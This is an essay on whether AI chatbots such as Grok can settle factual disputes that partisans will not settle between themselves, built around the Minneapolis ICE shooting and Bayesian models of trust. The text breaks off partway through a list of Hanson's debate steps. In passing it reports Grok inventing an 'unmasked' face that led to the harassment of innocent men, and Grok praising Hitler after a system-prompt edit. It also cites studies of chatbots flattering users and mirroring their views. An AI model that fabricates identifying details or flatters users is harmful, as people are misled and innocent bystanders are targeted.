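# Should AI systems settle factual disputes that people will not accept from one another?

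## The question and the terms it needs

An AI arbiter is an AI system that people ask which side of a factual dispute is right. The most visible one is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside the social network X. A user who doubts a post replies to it with "@grok is this true?", and Grok's answer, the verdict, appears beneath the question, where anyone reading the thread can see it. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that this usually takes seconds, and cites a count of more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Some of the people asking are merely curious, but others are arguing with someone whose word they will not take and want a verdict. Whether an AI deserves trust in that role depends on what they are arguing about and on what happens after the verdict, as an argument from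 January 2026 shows.

On 7 January, an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good, 37, at the wheel of her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed it. President Trump posted a clip and wrote that Good "violently, willfully, and viciously ran over the ICE Officer" and that he seemed to have fired in self-defence. The city's mayor, Jacob Frey, had watched the footage too and called the self-defence account "bullshit". Journalists at the German broadcaster DW examined two videos frame by frame for *Fact check* (2026). They saw the front wheels turned away from the agent and the agent still on his feet as the car drove off, and they rated Trump's claim false. Reuters reporters compared footage from several cameras, including the agent's phone, for *New video of Renee Good's fatal encounter with ICE agent in Minneapolis*. They concluded that he fired the first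 of three shots as the car was moving past him.

Part of the argument on X took place in the replies to a post by Paul Graham, an investor who criticises Trump but is respected by many on the technology industry's right. Dylan Matthews describes two of these replies in *Pro-social media*. One user asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run over the agent, Jonathan Ross, and Grok answered that she had not, based on a photo and eyewitness testimony. Another user asked whether Ross was justified in using lethal force, and Grok again answered no. Matthews writes that many of the conservatives in the thread disliked this, but he gives no count of how many objected or changed their minds.

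Grok answered both questions in the same way. They are not the same kind of question.

### Disputes of fact, disputes of value, and mixed disputes

A dispute of fact is about what happened or how things stand, such as whether the car ran Ross over, and evidence could in principle settle it. A dispute of value is about what is good or fair, or what ought to be done, such as whether the United States should abolish ICE. Americans split 45% to 45% on that question in YouGov's *How watching video of the Minneapolis ICE shooting affects Americans' polarized views* (2026). Two people could agree on every fact about the agency and still disagree about abolishing it.

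"Was the shooting justified?" is a mixed dispute, because the answer depends on facts and on a standard for judging them. Seth Stoughton, a law professor who studies policing, separates the two in FactCheck.org's *Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video* (2026). Viewers may disagree about whether the agent stood in front of the car or next to it at a given moment. Those who agree that he stood next to it may still disagree about whether he was in danger, or whether deadly force was appropriate. Stoughton expects investigators to ask whether the agent unnecessarily put himself in the car's path, whether a reasonable officer in his position would have perceived a threat of serious injury or death, and, if so, whether he could have stepped out of the way instead of shooting. There is also a written standard in the policy of ICE's parent department, which as of 2023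 allowed force "only when no reasonably effective, safe, and feasible alternative appears to exist".

With that much in hand, anyone can take the mixed question apart and see which pieces an arbiter could have decided that month.

| Part of the dispute | Kind | What an arbiter could properly answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car run Ross over? | Fact | No. DW shows him standing as it drives away. |
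| Did the car touch him? | Fact | Apparently, but not settled. Reuters saw what looked like contact and could not determine how it came about. |
| Was Good trying to hit him? | Fact about a state of mind | The wheels turned away from him, which counts against it. No footage records intent. |
| What does the department's policy require? | Fact | The text of the rule. |
| Would a reasonable officer have perceived a deadly threat? | Mixed | Positions and timings, yes. What counts as "reasonable" is for investigators and courts. |
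| Should the law allow officers this much latitude? | Value | No verdict, only the arguments. |

The second row is the awkward one. In the YouGov poll, 67% of Republicans thought that Good's car had hit an agent, compared with only 13% of Democrats. Republicans were also far more likely to believe that she was trying to run an agent over (53% against 3%). An arbiter that ruled on each claim separately would have rejected Trump's "ran over", but would also have had to tell many Democrats that the car may well have touched the agent. A single verdict on the whole dispute would obscure these separate findings.

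Grok's second answer, as Matthews reports it, skipped this work. Ed Obayashi, a specialist in use-of-force cases, told FactCheck.org that investigators would need months, perhaps more than a year, to reach a conclusion. A flat "not justified" before then may turn out to be correct, but it includes a judgement about reasonableness that the video alone cannot supply. Matthews got similar answers, with a few more caveats, from the leading chatbots of three other companies.

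Users don't separate the factual parts of a question from the value judgments in it either. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected more than a million posts from X threads involving Grok and found people asking it about elections, wars and vaccine safety. In one thread, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates Grok would choose, "considering strictly Competence, Capacity, and Credibility". Grok gave Peter Obi a narrow edge for a cleaner record. What the three men did in office is a matter of fact, but how much a clean record should count against experience or policy is a value judgment, even with the word "strictly" in the question.

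Settling the factual pieces would probably do only a little to settle the quarrel, judging by polls of people who had seen video of the shooting. A Quinnipiac poll found that 82% of voters had seen one, according to Fox 5 DC's *Majority of voters think Minneapolis shooting was not justified, new poll shows*. Republicans still called the shooting justified by 77% to 10%, and Democrats called it unjustified by 92% to 4%. YouGov offered a randomly chosen half of its respondents two short videos before asking about the encounter. Among Republicans who watched, 23% said that Good was not trying to run the agent over and 24% called the shooting unjustified, compared with 14% and 16% of Republicans who were not offered the videos. Among Democrats, 47% of those who watched said that Good had not followed orders, compared with 27% of those not offered the videos. The comparison leaves out the one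 in ten who declined to watch, which may make the effect look larger than it was. Even so, both parties shifted towards facts that were inconvenient for them, but they stayed very far apart on the mixed question of whether the shooting was justified.

### Accuracy, acceptance and authority

An arbiter's rulings on the factual part of a dispute can be judged separately for accuracy and acceptance. *Accuracy* is how often the arbiter's verdicts match the truth or, where nobody knows the truth, the best reference judgement available, such as that of a panel of fact-checkers. *Acceptance* means that a person who disagreed beforehand moves towards the verdict, or at least agrees to act on it. Agreement from people who already held that view does not count as acceptance.

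Either can occur without the other. Grok's answer that Good was not trying to hit Ross fits the direction of the wheels, but much of its audience rejected it. The reverse happened in the same few days. Ross wore a mask in the bystanders' videos, and when users on X asked Grok to "unmask" him, it generated a face. In NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), the image analyst Hany Farid explained that such software tends to invent facial details, so the result can look sharp without identifying anyone. The picture spread anyway, along with the name Steve Grove. It is unclear where the name came from, but furious strangers turned on at least two Steve Groves who had nothing to do with the shooting. A generated portrait is not strictly a verdict, but the people who asked for it wanted to know a fact, and many of them believed the result.

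The third matter is *authority*, meaning what anyone may do because of a verdict. Good's family has filed civil suits against the federal government (CBS News, *Family of Renee Good files civil suits against federal government*, 1 October 2026), and a court judgment in those suits would bind the losing side whether or not it agreed. Grok's reply to a stranger on X binds nobody, though a platform could give such replies some force in several ways.

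The mildest intervention is to answer when someone asks. The person who wanted a verdict gets one, and everyone else can scroll past. A platform can go further and add context that no reader requested, such as a line under a video giving the sequence of events. More bluntly, it can use a warning label to alert every reader that something is wrong with a post, while leaving the post visible. It can also reduce the post's reach by showing it to fewer people without taking it down, and the author may never find out. Finally, it can remove the post or the whole account.

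These steps differ in how much they take from the person who loses the dispute and in whether anyone can catch a mistake. An answer or a label leaves the disputed post up, so a sceptical reader can compare the two, but removal takes away what the reader would need to check. An error rate that is tolerable in a chatbot's replies could therefore be indefensible in a system that deletes content. A gun shop owner in Missouri, one of the two men the mob mistook for Ross, said that Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal, PolitiFact reported. Whatever the reason for the removal, he had been in Missouri on the day of the shooting and could no longer use that page to tell people.

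### The arbiters before chatbots

Before users turned to chatbots, platforms and their users had tried two other kinds of arbiter. Professional fact-checkers are journalists, at outlets such as PolitiFact and Snopes, who research a claim and publish a rating with their reasons. They are few, research takes time, and they mostly pick claims they expect to find false. Wack and Warren cite figures showing that ratings of "true" or "mostly true" make up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's. X then built Community Notes, in which users write corrections and rate one another's, and a note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Under X's rules, a note confirming that a post is accurate cannot appear. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) describes how platforms, including Meta, cut back on professional fact-checkers while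 users turned to chatbots. xAI did not intend Grok mainly as a fact-checking tool, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), but X's users adopted it as one. Grok was attractive because it takes almost any claim from almost anyone, can return "true" as easily as "false", and answers while people are still arguing.

### How a chatbot arrives at a verdict

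Grok, ChatGPT and their competitors each run on a large language model, or LLM. Its maker first trains it to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text, and the model absorbs a great deal of information along with the balance of opinion in that text. According to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, newspapers and academic publishers make up a much larger share of the training text than of the internet. The maker then trains the model further, typically by having people or other models score sample answers and adjusting it towards the ones that score well. This second stage influences how readily a chatbot hedges, refuses, or defers to experts, and there is no neutral way to do it. "All models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences," the computing professor Jeremy Blackburn told PolitiFact.

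The training text stops at some date, so the model alone has no information about a shooting that took place this morning. With web search, the chatbot's software sends out a query and gives the model passages from the resulting pages along with the user's question. The model then answers using those passages and its training. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *AI bot Grok suggests facts ‘clash with some MAGA expectations’* notes that Grok launched in 2023 with live access to both the web and posts on X. Verdicts on breaking news therefore depend on whatever people have published so far, including rumours. Tommaso Canetta, an Italian fact-checker, told DW that these models have an issue with their "diet", and that untrustworthy sources will mostly produce untrustworthy answers.

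Finally, the system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. The operator can change it without retraining the model, and one edit can alter everyone's answers. In 2025 xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days, according to The Argument, Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI had to reverse many of the changes.

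Canetta saw a clear danger that Musk, a fierce supporter of Trump, could control the information Grok is fed for political ends. Grok's answers about Renee Good still went against Trump's account. But a conservative in Graham's thread might have suspected that the training text leaned left, and a progressive in another thread might have suspected Musk's instructions. Neither could have told from Grok's few sentences how much of the verdict came from the training text, the scoring, the search results or the system prompt.

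## Theory: why each side discounts an arbiter that rules against it

Someone who rejects a verdict may be stubborn, or she may be reasoning correctly from what she already believed. A verdict she finds implausible is evidence about the arbiter as well as the claim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much her view of each should change.

### One verdict, two readers

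Most Republicans in the YouGov poll believed that Renee Good's car touched the agent, but few Democrats did. Suppose Dana gives this claim a probability of 10% and Ben gives it 90%. They ask an AI arbiter that neither has used before. Both think there is a 50% chance that the arbiter is reliable, meaning that its verdicts are right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that its verdicts are no better than a coin flip. The arbiter rules that the claim is true.

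The rule is easiest to apply to odds. Dana's 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Her new odds are the old ones multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this verdict if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the car touched the agent, the probability of a "true" verdict is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If it did not, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. The ratio is about 2.3, which raises Dana's probability from 10% to 21% and Ben's from 90% to 95%.

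The same verdict changes how much they trust the arbiter. Dana thinks the claim is probably false, so she would give a reliable arbiter only an 18% chance of ruling "true" (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), compared with 50% for an arbiter that flips a coin. The ruling therefore lowers her trust. Ben would give a reliable arbiter an 82% chance of ruling "true", so his trust goes up.

| | Dana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
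| Belief in the claim, before and after | 10% → 21% | 90% → 95% |
| Trust that the arbiter is reliable, before and after | 50% → 26% | 50% → 62% |
| Likelihood ratio of its next verdict | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Neither of them has made a mistake. Dana has even moved towards the verdict, though she still thinks it is probably wrong. The last row shows the bigger change. Suppose neither has an opinion on the next question, so both start at 50%. If the arbiter rules "true" again, Dana goes to 61% and Ben to 75%, so they now disagree where they didn't before. If the arbiter had ruled against Dana on three separate claims that she put at 10%, her trust in it would have fallen to about 4%.

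The coin-flip arbiter is lightly adapted from a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people reason this way. They had 131 volunteers rate a source's reliability from 0 to 10, then rate it again after hearing the source make a claim, such as a nurse recommending plenty of fluids for a cough or, less plausibly, Valium. Ratings fell by about 1.1 points after unexpected claims and rose by about 0.5 after expected ones. When they repeated this with 79 online workers, ratings again rose after expected claims but fell by only 0.2 after unexpected ones, too little to distinguish from no change. A third experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants still found a source's second, unrelated claim 0.6 points more convincing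 if the first had been expected than if it had been surprising. So people seem to use a claim to judge its source, at least on matters where they have nothing at stake.

Collins and colleagues also found that when a disreputable source, such as a drug addict, made a claim, people believed the claim less than before they heard who was making it. A source they considered no more reliable than a coin flip would have left their belief unchanged. Someone who saw an AI arbiter as they saw the disreputable source would take its ruling that a claim is true as a reason to think the claim is false.

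Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024) simulated a political version of the example in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief*. In each pair of groups, one gave a side's claims an 80% chance of being true and the other gave them 20%, but both held the same opinion of an authority. The authority debunked five of the claims, and after each one the groups revised their views of the topic, of how much the authority cared about accuracy and of whether it was biased. In most of the 243 pairs, the groups still disagreed about the topic afterwards, and in some of those they also came to disagree about the authority. The authority then debunked five claims on a new topic, on which both groups had started at 50%. This left them a median of 8 percentage points apart, and as much as 30 in the worst cases. How often the groups disagreed depends on the starting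 beliefs that Radkani and colleagues chose to simulate, but disagreement could spread to the authority and the new topic even though no simulated person was biased in handling evidence.

### A track record that both sides can check

Dana lowered her trust in the arbiter because she could check it only against her own opinion of the disputed claim. A better test would use questions whose answers she and Ben both already know. A reliable arbiter gets each one right with probability 0.9 and a coin flip with probability 0.5, so each correct verdict multiplies the odds that the arbiter is reliable by 1.8. Ten in a row multiply the odds by 1.8 to the tenth power, or about 357. That would raise trust from 50% to 99.7%, and even Dana's reduced 26% would rise to 99%. Each wrong answer divides the odds by 5, so nine correct answers out of ten multiply them by about 40, and eight out of ten by only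 about 4.

If the ten questions come first, the verdict about the car moves Dana from 10% to about 50%, and her trust in the arbiter barely changes. She is still undecided, as she should be after starting at 10% and hearing from a source that is right 90% of the time. A second, equally accurate arbiter would take her to 90%, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's, and two chatbots trained on much the same text probably share many of their errors.

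When participants in *I don't trust them* (2024) were asked why they trusted a source of their choice, 27% mentioned its history of accuracy or its reputation, and 15% mentioned the references it gave.

The ten-question test easily rules out an arbiter that answers at random, but hardly anyone who distrusts Grok or ChatGPT thinks it does that. The more common worry is that it answers accurately about boiling points and capital cities but slants its answers about politics. Such an arbiter would pass the test exactly as often as a reliable one, so Dana can't tell them apart by adding more questions.

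Even a slight suspicion of this kind makes an unwelcome ruling much less persuasive. Suppose Dana starts out thinking there is a 45% chance that the arbiter is reliable, a 45% chance that it answers by coin flip, and a 10% chance that it is honest on neutral questions but always takes Ben's side in politics. Ten correct answers nearly rule out the coin flip and leave her 82% confident that the arbiter is reliable. When it then rules against her about the car, that confidence drops to 45%, and her belief in the claim rises only to 28%, instead of the 50% she would have reached without the suspicion.

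To remove the suspicion, she would need to see the arbiter do something a slanted one would not. It could build a record of being right about political disputes that later events settled to both sides' satisfaction, or rule against the side it supposedly favours. In simulations by Radkani and colleagues, debunking worked better when people thought the authority was biased towards the claims it was debunking, which they compare to the saying that only Nixon could go to China.

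### Why more evidence may not bring agreement

Dana and Ben went to an arbiter because neither would take the other's word. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that, under certain conditions, two rational people could not get into that position. His theorem assumes that they have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either learns anything the other doesn't. It also assumes that their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge: each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Under these assumptions, the two numbers must be equal, even if they rest on quite different evidence.

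The proof starts from all the possibilities consistent with what is common knowledge between Dana and Ben. Ben's probability must be 90% in every one of them, whatever his private evidence, or else the number would not be common knowledge. His average over those possibilities is therefore also 90%, and by the same reasoning Dana's is 10%. But both are averages for the same event, over the same possibilities, under the same prior, so they must be equal.

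Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it once in private, and one sees heads and the other tails. The first thinks the next toss has a 2/3 chance of heads, and the second thinks 1/3. When they tell each other these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, but they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised estimates. The intuition is that another person's disagreement is a sign of evidence you haven't seen.

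Strangers on X rarely meet these conditions. Aumann points out that telling someone your probability makes it common knowledge only if you trust each other. He also concedes that people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily", and reports the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already thought. An arbiter could help two people who share a prior and lack only a trustworthy way to pool what they know. Helping people who read the same evidence differently is harder.

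Two people with different priors may still disagree about a claim however much evidence they share. Older theory predicts that they will end up agreeing if they watch the same endless stream of signals and each knows how often a given signal appears when the claim is true and when it is false. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) drops the condition that they know these frequencies. Its two people are nearly certain how to read the signals but allow a small chance that they are wrong. However small that uncertainty, it can take a form that leaves both almost sure that they will end up far apart.

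To put numbers on their example, suppose Ben expects "yes" signals to make up 80% of the stream if the claim is true, and Dana expects 81%. Each allows for a range less than one point wide around their own figure, plus a tiny chance that the signals mean nothing. If the stream settles at 80%, Ben concludes that the claim is true. Dana thinks an informative stream would not have produced that frequency, so she decides the signals are worthless and returns to her prior. If the two began by giving the claim probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, they finish at least 1/3 apart whatever the stream shows. Beforehand, each was confident of learning the truth and equally confident that the other would not learn it.

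That example is contrived, and whether the disagreement lasts depends on how much probability people assign to large surprises. It lasts under some standard distributions (the Pareto and the log-normal) and disappears under others, including the normal. The two people may also agree closely for a long time before their views diverge. Acemoglu and colleagues' story about a university president reviewing a promotion applies best to arbiters. She has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work, so three papers in it impress her and five impress her more. At 2,000 papers, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. An arbiter that had ruled against Dana's party 200 times in a row would raise the same kind of doubt in Dana, and each further ruling would persuade her less.

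Both models leave open where trust comes from in the first place. On most political questions nobody shows the public the right answer afterwards, so people have to check their sources against their own judgement. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, work out what follows if that judgement is slightly biased. Their people follow a long series of issues. Each source has an accuracy, which is the correlation of its reports with the truth, and a slant, which is their correlation with the conservative position (negative for a liberal source). Each person's own reasoning has an accuracy *a*, which is low, and a bias *b*, which is small. The crucial assumption is that people are certain their own reasoning has no bias. In every other respect they are perfect Bayesians. In the simplest case, where people see one source at a time and know how accurate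 their own reasoning is, they end up with:

trust in a source = its true accuracy + (*b* × its slant) / *a*

Because *a* is small, dividing by it turns a slight bias into a large distortion. Suppose a conservative's reasoning has an accuracy *a* of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 earns a trust of 0.6, which matches its accuracy. A right-wing source with an accuracy of only 0.4 and a slant of 0.6 earns 0.4 + (0.1 × 0.6) / 0.2 = 0.7, so the conservative prefers the less accurate source. A liberal with the opposite bias gives the same source a trust of 0.1.

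A person with weak hunches doesn't expect even an excellent source to agree with them very often, so a little extra agreement that comes from a shared slant looks like a sign of great accuracy. The error grows once people know which party holds which position on each issue. With the same numbers, the conservative sees the neutral source as leaning left, with a slant of about −0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the liberal sees it as leaning right by the same amount. Reading both sides' outlets may not correct this and in some cases increases disagreement.

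Gentzkow and colleagues find that if everyone relies on the same unbiased source, disagreement stays small even though people are biased. A monopolist facing two equally large camps would choose to be neutral. Its audience would agree with one another but trust it less than it deserved. When competitors can enter the market cheaply, some cater to each camp, and disagreement rises to at least half its maximum if people's bias is as large as their accuracy.

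### From the models to an AI arbiter

Together, the models predict that opinion of an AI arbiter will split along party lines as it issues more verdicts, even if they are accurate. If the facts in a given month mostly favour one party, an arbiter that reports them correctly will look partisan to the other party's supporters. The verdicts should also sway people who are unsure of the facts more than people who are certain of them.

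Whose side people think the AI is on should matter too. Grok's answers about the Minneapolis shooting ought to have carried unusual weight with conservatives who were confident that Musk's chatbot leaned their way. But that confidence is essential: in simulations by Radkani and colleagues, people who only vaguely supposed that the authority was on their side quickly decided that it was against them. Suspected bias should weaken a verdict, and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with this.

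The market result suggests that a single AI consulted by both parties would keep their beliefs closer together than several rival AIs would, because each camp could pick the rival it preferred. Rivals could become partisan even without partisan owners, since a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings could drift towards their views. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) models that process. But a single arbiter would also spread its errors to everyone. In an experiment reported in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), groups that judged content without an AI indicator were right about 54% of the time. Groups that saw an indicator were right well below half the time when the AI was wrong.

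Gentzkow and colleagues treat a source's accuracy as fixed, so people can learn it from a long record. But a chatbot's owner can change its instructions overnight, so ten correct verdicts from last month's version are weaker evidence about the accuracy of this month's.

Another assumption in the models is that Dana wants only to be right. But she gains almost nothing from being right about whether a car touched a man in another city, and she may lose friends by agreeing with the other party about it. Gentzkow and colleagues include such loyalties in the small bias *b*, which they hold constant, though they grant that ideology could in turn affect bias and drive people further apart. Radkani and colleagues leave motivated reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence to favour a welcome conclusion, to future versions of their model. Motivated reasoning is hard to distinguish from honest Bayesian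 doubt because both make people distrust unwelcome news. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes an experiment designed to tell them apart.

The models also leave out what people lose by admitting an error. They describe private beliefs, but a dispute on X has an audience. A verdict could move Dana from 10% to 50%, and she could still reply that the bot is rigged because conceding in front of her followers would be humiliating. Angry replies under a verdict are therefore poor evidence that nobody accepted it.

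## Arguments that both sides could come to trust an AI arbiter, and the objections

Dana could not tell an honest arbiter from one that is accurate about boiling points but slanted about politics. People who think AI could settle disputes like hers have mostly tried to solve this problem, and their proposals differ in whom she would have to trust instead of the arbiter.

### An arbiter for each side

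Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of advanced AI, thinks each side could have its own arbiter. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he argued that many hot-button questions have a factual answer that is difficult or expensive to find, so people with different biases end up with different answers. Some forecasters and experts do better than others on such questions, which suggests that more and better thinking would help, and AI could supply enormous amounts of it.

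Getting both sides to believe the result is harder. Shulman proposes that developers train a model to predict events. If its training text stops in 2021, they can ask it about 2022 and score the answers. They would then use interpretability techniques, which examine what a neural network computes internally, to find how the model represents what is actually happening in the world. A model should need such a representation to predict well. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each do this separately and compare the answers. If rival teams kept getting the same answers, a voter who understood none of the engineering would still have a reason to believe them. Shulman compares this to geology, where scientists of every religion agree about dinosaurs and plate tectonics even though the world's religions have incompatible creation stories.

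This could help Dana a good deal. Suppose her own party built the arbiter, so her 10% suspicion is now that it always takes her side in politics, rather than Ben's. It gets the ten neutral questions right and then rules against her about the car. An arbiter that always favoured her would never have done that, so the ruling removes her suspicion, and her belief in the claim rises from 10% to 50%. When she suspected the arbiter of favouring Ben, the same ruling raised her belief only to 28%.

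But agreement between the two systems is informative only if they could have disagreed. Shulman would let each side start from an existing model, and today's models learn from much the same text. Training on real outcomes should remove some of the errors they share, although he points out that there is only one history to train on. A model that has learned whether there was a recession in 2008 has also learned something about that year's unemployment, so questions about the two are no longer separate tests. Many political disputes also have no outcome to train on. For example, no later event is likely to reveal what Renee Good intended.

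Dana also can't carry out the audit herself. She has to trust whoever on her side did it, and someone else on her side can always announce a system that gives the opposite answer. Shulman grants that a bystander without technical skills may be left "epistemically helpless" about which system is honest. He hopes enough institutions could repeat the procedure that a lie about its results would be as easy to expose as an arithmetic error.

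Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. Local officials in Wuhan may have played down the first cases because a panic could have hurt their careers. If their superiors had trusted an honest AI adviser, the officials could have followed its advice and been safe from blame. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other laboratories' tests while it botched its own. An AI adviser that the president trusted could have shown him the harm the delay would do, including the votes he would lose. Politicians also hesitated to pay for vaccines before the trials had finished, because they would look foolish if the vaccines failed. Shulman suggests that if everyone had known the advice of a public "HonestGPT", refusing to buy would have become the embarrassing choice. Later, when many Republicans turned against the vaccines, they could have learned even from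 a system made by conservatives (he suggests Grok) that conservatives were dying disproportionately.

In most of these cases the AI's advice works by changing who gets blamed. An official who follows well-known advice is protected, and one who ignores it has to explain why. This is easier than changing Dana's mind, and Shulman thinks the political effect would be enormous if even 5% of voters took such advice seriously and switched their votes because of it. However, the adviser would need a reputation for honesty with all parties before the crisis began, and it is unclear how it would get one. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also asked whether the president's opponents would have used their own advisers to find ways of delaying the vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that much of the public would think such sabotage "absolutely horrible", though he conceded that voters often fail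 to spot it. Shulman also expects that AI advice would have improved decisions about school closures, but how to weigh infections against lost learning is a value judgment that a forecast of both can't settle.

Shulman's own worry is that people will ask for an AI that protects their beliefs rather than an honest one. Few would pay for a service that openly promised to lie to them, and even the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda*, which means "truth". But someone who considers their religion or politics beyond doubt might notice that honest AI tends to weaken people's commitment to it, and ask for an AI that helps them keep their good values. That AI would reason normally about whether a tap will turn on, but differently about anything near the protected beliefs. It could also argue for them very convincingly. Hardly any scientists will argue that the Earth is a few thousand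 years old, but an AI could write as many polished defences of that view as a believer wanted to read. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will bring people much closer together on empirical questions.

People may end up with an AI that protects their convictions even if they never ask for one. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, quotes a study whose participants rated flattering AI answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones and could not tell the two apart. In the study's example, a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model's answer attributed the lie to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. People may be less easily flattered about whether a car touched a man than about their own conduct, but the finding still counts against any plan that relies on users to recognise and prefer an honest AI.

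### One answer for everyone

Shulman's scheme needs technology that developers have not yet perfected, but a second argument relies on chatbots people already use. Matthews distinguishes media that divide a population's sense of reality from media that unify it. Matthews puts social media in the first group, because its algorithms choose what each user will find infuriating or motivating, and American network television in the second. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts. Matthews expects chatbots to resemble the newscasts because a model behaves much the same for everyone until the user gives it context.

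The Argument gives reasons to expect rival companies' models to resemble one another too. Only the largest companies and states can afford the computing power for a leading model, and those companies use overlapping training text and hire from the same few thousand researchers. They also train their models to follow mainstream expert opinion, so even the mistakes tend to be conventional. The philosopher Dan Williams calls chatbots a "technocratising" force, meaning that they shift influence back to experts after social media shifted it to the public. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word to his essay of 3 March.

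In a passage quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), Williams also argues that a company hoping to profit from selling expert-level intelligence would damage its product and risk lawsuits by making it partisan or unreliable. He expects chatbots to be more persuasive than human experts. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, he credits them with answering each person's doubts patiently and without condescension. A Financial Times test found that chatbots nudged people towards moderate positions, though a critic in UnHerd (2026) called its analysis questionable at best.

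People may still reject the shared answer. Matthews himself says that asking a chatbot doesn't imply deferring to it. In the model by Gentzkow and colleagues, a single source kept disagreement small because everybody relied on it. If conservatives decide that chatbots are liberal and stop asking them, the chatbots could keep giving the same answers without reducing political disagreement.

An AI may also give different people different answers. Many chatbots now remember past conversations, and researchers at MIT and Penn State found that over long conversations such features often make a model more agreeable or lead it to mirror the user's views (Zewe, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). This kind of flattery makes Matthews most hesitant about his prediction, although he suspects it affects only a minority of users. The risk is lower in a public reply on X than in a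 private chat, because Dana and Ben would both see the same reply and the AI could not tell each of them what they wanted to hear.

Even if the chatbots keep agreeing, they may all be wrong. If three arbiters are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about one time in a thousand. If they are effectively copies of one another, all three will be wrong one time in ten, but their agreement will look just as impressive. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a critical blog post, calls LLMs expressions of conventional wisdom and concludes that they will certainly be wrong about many things, because expert opinion is. Training adds to the problem, because a model fitted to do well on average across a huge body of text will do worst on unusual cases and new evidence, and it may give no sign that it is dealing with either.

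Network television shows what can go wrong. In 1961 CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, Matthews notes, Smith could say the same things about civil disobedience without getting into trouble. Americans shared a picture of the world in 1961, but it was slanted, and the networks made it hard to challenge.

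Williams accepts much of this. In Hvylya's account, he grants that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots might reduce the variety of views in society. From Arse to Elbow quotes his defence that chatbots will still be much more reliable than most of the sources people really use. That seems a fair standard for accuracy, since the person asking Grok about a video would otherwise have relied on strangers in the replies. It is less helpful for judging whether people will accept a chatbot's answers. A conservative who believes that universities and newspapers lean left will object to a chatbot because it agrees with them, even if three more chatbots give the same answer.

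Another objection concerns who owns the chatbots. Roper argues that people would be exchanging the old media owners for AI companies with even less interest in challenging the powerful. He notes that Google has begun testing a feature that rewrites publishers' headlines, so the company that answers a question could also change how the evidence looks. Similarly, Shulman imagines someone who is deciding how to regulate OpenAI and consults ChatGPT, which recommends rules very favourable to OpenAI. The advice could be sound, but the person would have good reason to doubt it. The Argument leaves open who will control these systems, and warns that a dominant AI could be trained to oppose liberal democracy.

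A deeper objection is that the approach misunderstands political conflict. *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) criticises accounts of democracy in which "cool reasoning replaces the jostle of politics". Even if an arbiter got Dana and Ben to agree on every frame of the video, each would still want their own side to win.

### Giving both sides a hearing

The economist Robin Hanson thinks it is possible to argue an LLM out of conventional wisdom. In Overcoming Bias' *LLM-judged policy debates*, he claims that the usual view of a policy often conflicts with details that specialists know, and that specialists who point this out get accused of political bias. An LLM asked a simple question will give the usual view. It has also absorbed most of the awkward details, however, and it can recognise the conflict if someone points it out. So Hanson would have two opponents do the pointing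 out:

1. The debaters choose a policy claim and an LLM to judge it. All three publish an opening position of about 100 words or less, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100.
2. By a deadline, such as the next day, each debater publishes an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources.
3. The LLM responds to both analyses and publishes a new position.
4. Each debater replies with another analysis and position, and the LLM responds and revises its own position again.
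5. The debaters reply once more, and the LLM gives its final analysis and verdict.

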